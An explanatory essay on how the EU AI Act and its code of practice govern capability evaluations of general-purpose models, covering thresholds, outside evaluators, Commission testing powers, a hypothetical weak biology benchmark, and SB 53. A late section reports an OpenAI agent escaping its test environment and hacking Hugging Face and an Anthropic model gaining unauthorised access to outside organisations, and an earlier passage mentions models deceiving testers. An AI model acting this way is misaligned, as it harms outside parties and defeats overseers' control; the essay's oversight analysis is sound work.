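The European Union's AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. By contrast, AEF-1 can't make a developer give an evaluator access, and NIST's guidance on benchmark tests is voluntary. The Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine those that don't. But the Act names no benchmark and sets no passing score, so developers still make most of the choices about how to evaluate their models and must defend those choices to the Commission's AI Office.

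The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole oversight of AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model. The amendments did not change the main provisions on evaluation, which are Articles 51, 55 and 92.

### Which models the strictest rules cover

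A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The strictest rules apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter this category. It may have "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools that include benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

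The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

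The threshold's main advantage is that a developer can work this out before training starts. But computation is a poor measure of ability because training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ three years later, well below the threshold.

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when the Commission itself designates a model. The list, shown in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, includes the model's number of parameters, training data, computation, types of input and output, benchmark results, and numbers of business and other users. The Commission advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a modestly sized model that works well as an agent could still be designated.

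The developer is usually the first to judge whether its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission has designated a model, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

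Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when technology makes this necessary. It does so through delegated acts, which take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of national governments objects. Politicians can therefore block a bad criterion, though few could judge whether a biology benchmark was sound. The text in force in late July 2026 still had the threshold of 10²⁵ and no list of benchmarks.

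### The duty to evaluate and the code of practice

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised methods that reflect "the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

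Until the EU has an official standard for this work, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission published the code in July 2025. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed it. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A signatory can cite the code instead, but the Commission could still find that it had broken the law, because the Act presumes compliance only for developers that follow an official European standard. The Commission can also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

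### What signatories have to justify

Signatories must write a framework that defines levels of dangerous ability and explains how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. This resembles pre-registering a threshold, except that the plan goes to the AI Office instead of a public registry. They then send the AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe the evaluations, include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and describe conditions that would invalidate that reasoning.

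These requirements address gaps that Reed and colleagues found in all three of the safety reports they graded.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The exception is sensible for a model that fails even very easy tests, but it gives developers a reason to call a weak test conclusive.

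A good benchmark can also mislead if the developer runs it badly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must make a state-of-the-art effort to get the model's best performance, for example by giving it tools, more computing time or extra training. That effort must match what people who might misuse the model could do. Signatories must also minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers.

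### When an outside evaluator is required

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

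The exception for similarly safe models relies partly on benchmark scores, so the choice of benchmark can decide whether any outsider tests the model. For example, o3 looked no more dangerous than o1 on the easier version of the virology test that OpenAI used, although o3 did better on the harder version. The code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and no known differences between the models that would raise the risk. However, the developer makes that comparison, and the AI Office may not check it before release.

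The other exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered poor terms. The AI Office should ask whom the developer approached, what it offered them and why they declined.

Evaluators also need adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal values, its raw outputs, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code doesn't specify how much access is enough for a given test. In January 2026 researchers proposed three levels of access to make the expectations clearer.

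| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sending prompts and reading answers | Minimal |
| 2 | Some access to its internal workings | Substantial |
| 3 | Full access to its internal workings | Comprehensive |

Their taxonomy also covers how much time evaluators get. With more access, evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but there is a greater risk that someone steals the model or other secrets. The levels don't fit every assessment. At Anthropic, for example, METR had far better access to information than to unreleased models. Evaluators should therefore report model access, information and time separately.

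### The Commission can run its own tests

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself to check compliance if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can fine a developer that refuses access, whereas Anthropic was free to refuse METR's requests.

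*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to include the model's weights and everything the developer's own employees can use. It also lets the Commission make the developer switch off logs that would record the tests, which reduces the risk that secret questions will leak to the company.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff. It must also consider contracts with the developer under test, or any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This rule covers competitors better than AEF-1 does, but its 12-month minimum is short compared with the 48 months that *PNAS* uses. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

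The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Outside experts can help, but the Office still needs staff who can tell whether a developer chose a reasonable benchmark.

| Choice | Who makes it | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The computation threshold | The Commission, after the original law | Parliament or the Council |
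| Benchmark, harness and risk threshold | The developer | The Commission |
| Outside evaluator under the code | The developer | The Commission, if it finds the evaluation inadequate |
| Expert for an official evaluation | The Commission | The developer can object but has no veto |

### A weak biology benchmark

Suppose a developer releases a new model in November 2026 and wants to show that the model wouldn't help someone make a biological weapon. The developer chooses 200 multiple-choice questions about rare diseases and counts a score below 60% as low risk. The model scores 48%, so the developer reports low risk. But anyone can look up facts about diseases. Amateurs are more likely to lack the skill to work out why an experiment failed, and the model would have scored higher than most virologists on a test of that skill.

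The developer would have to explain in its report to the AI Office why recalling facts is a good measure of the danger and why 60% is the right threshold. It couldn't just say that other companies use the same test, because the code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond accepted best practice.

An outside evaluator might notice the problem, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. If the developer had claimed one of the exceptions, no outside evaluator would need to see the test.

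The AI Office could reject the explanation, demand more information or run a troubleshooting test itself. The scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts could prompt it to act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a majority of the panel can issue an alert, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to request documents. A company that had built a product on the model could lodge a formal complaint. A biologist who spotted the mistake in a published summary would have no equivalent right, though they could write to the panel.

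The Commission could require safeguards, restrict sales or order a recall if its own evaluation of a model raised serious concerns. In an urgent case, it could keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on preliminary evidence that the developer had broken the law.

The Commission could also impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land reports. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while a start-up with €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission would first have to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The developer could challenge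 the fine in the EU's courts.

The Commission can fine developers only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a bad choice of benchmark wouldn't be enough by itself. Ignoring the troubleshooting test would look negligent if virologists had been recommending it for a year before the release, but not if they published it a month afterward. The Commission can also fine companies for supplying misleading information, such as by running the better test and hiding the result.

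The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the same benchmark had supported one of these models, the Commission would have to wait until then.

The public might learn very little about any of this. The Act protects the confidentiality of the documents that developers submit. The code requires a public summary of the model report only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets the developer remove sensitive details. The summary could say that the biological risk was low without naming the benchmark. A fine might eventually lead to a published decision with the business secrets removed. But if the AI Office privately persuaded the developer to run a better test, the public might never learn that the original one was inadequate.

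In Bovens's terms, the Commission is a forum that can question developers and impose serious consequences, but most of the questioning happens in private. The Commission should at least publish the name of each benchmark a developer relied on and say whether it considered the benchmark adequate, since neither disclosure would help anyone make a weapon.

### The Commission's own researchers doubt benchmarks

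*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, reviews about 100 studies, published over about ten years, on the shortcomings of benchmarks. The studies found faults in individual tests, such as biased data, poor documentation, and questions that models had already seen in training. They also found problems with the whole practice. Developers have incentives to chase high scores, and many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to. Most also test text models once and in isolation, although people use models over long periods and together with other software.

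Eriksson and colleagues looked for studies that discuss the shortcomings of benchmarks, so their review can't show what share of benchmarks are bad. But it gives good reason not to base a legal decision on one score. If the Commission designates a model because of its benchmark results, it should use several tests and explain why they measure the relevant ability.

The review's criticisms apply even more strongly to the code's exception for similarly safe models. If a faulty benchmark leads the Commission to misclassify a model, the developer can dispute the decision, but if it helps a developer avoid outside evaluation, the people at risk don't know there is anything to dispute.

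### Does the law freeze a moving science?

Official criteria can go out of date faster than officials can change them. OpenAI, the main supporter of SWE-Bench Pro, recommended the benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew its recommendation in July. If the Commission had adopted the benchmark by delegated act in February, Parliament and the Council would have had three months to object, so it could have gained legal force only a few weeks before OpenAI withdrew its support.

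Defenders of the Act can reply that it avoids this problem by requiring methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers can switch to a better test without waiting for a new law, and may have to. This is a good answer for benchmarks, but not for the computation threshold, which stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it.

Flexibility also makes the law less predictable. A developer can't be sure that the AI Office will accept its test, and experts may disagree about which test is the best available. The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a list of tests it considers adequate for each risk, with their known faults, and revising it every few months. The list should be advisory, so that a developer could use a better test and explain the choice.

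### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first known test of the Commission's new powers concerns how developers contain their models during testing. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU was investigating. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

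Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests under the new rules covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name the companies. The European Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

No formal proceedings had begun by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing proceedings and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

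The companies may have a strong legal defence. The current text of Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this means the Act doesn't apply to the incidents. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company appears to have intended to test its model on real organisations.

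The Commission's better argument is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, and that requirement would mean little if all development were exempt. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The answer could also affect the biology example, because developers run most safety tests before release. Even if the exemption covers the testing, the developer relies on the results when it puts the model on the market, so the Commission should be able to ask whether those results were good enough.

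### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure than the EU Act does. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. In the biology example, the developer would have to publish such a summary. But the state can't order its own evaluation of the model as the Commission can, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalised for misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework, but not for honestly following a framework built on a weak benchmark.
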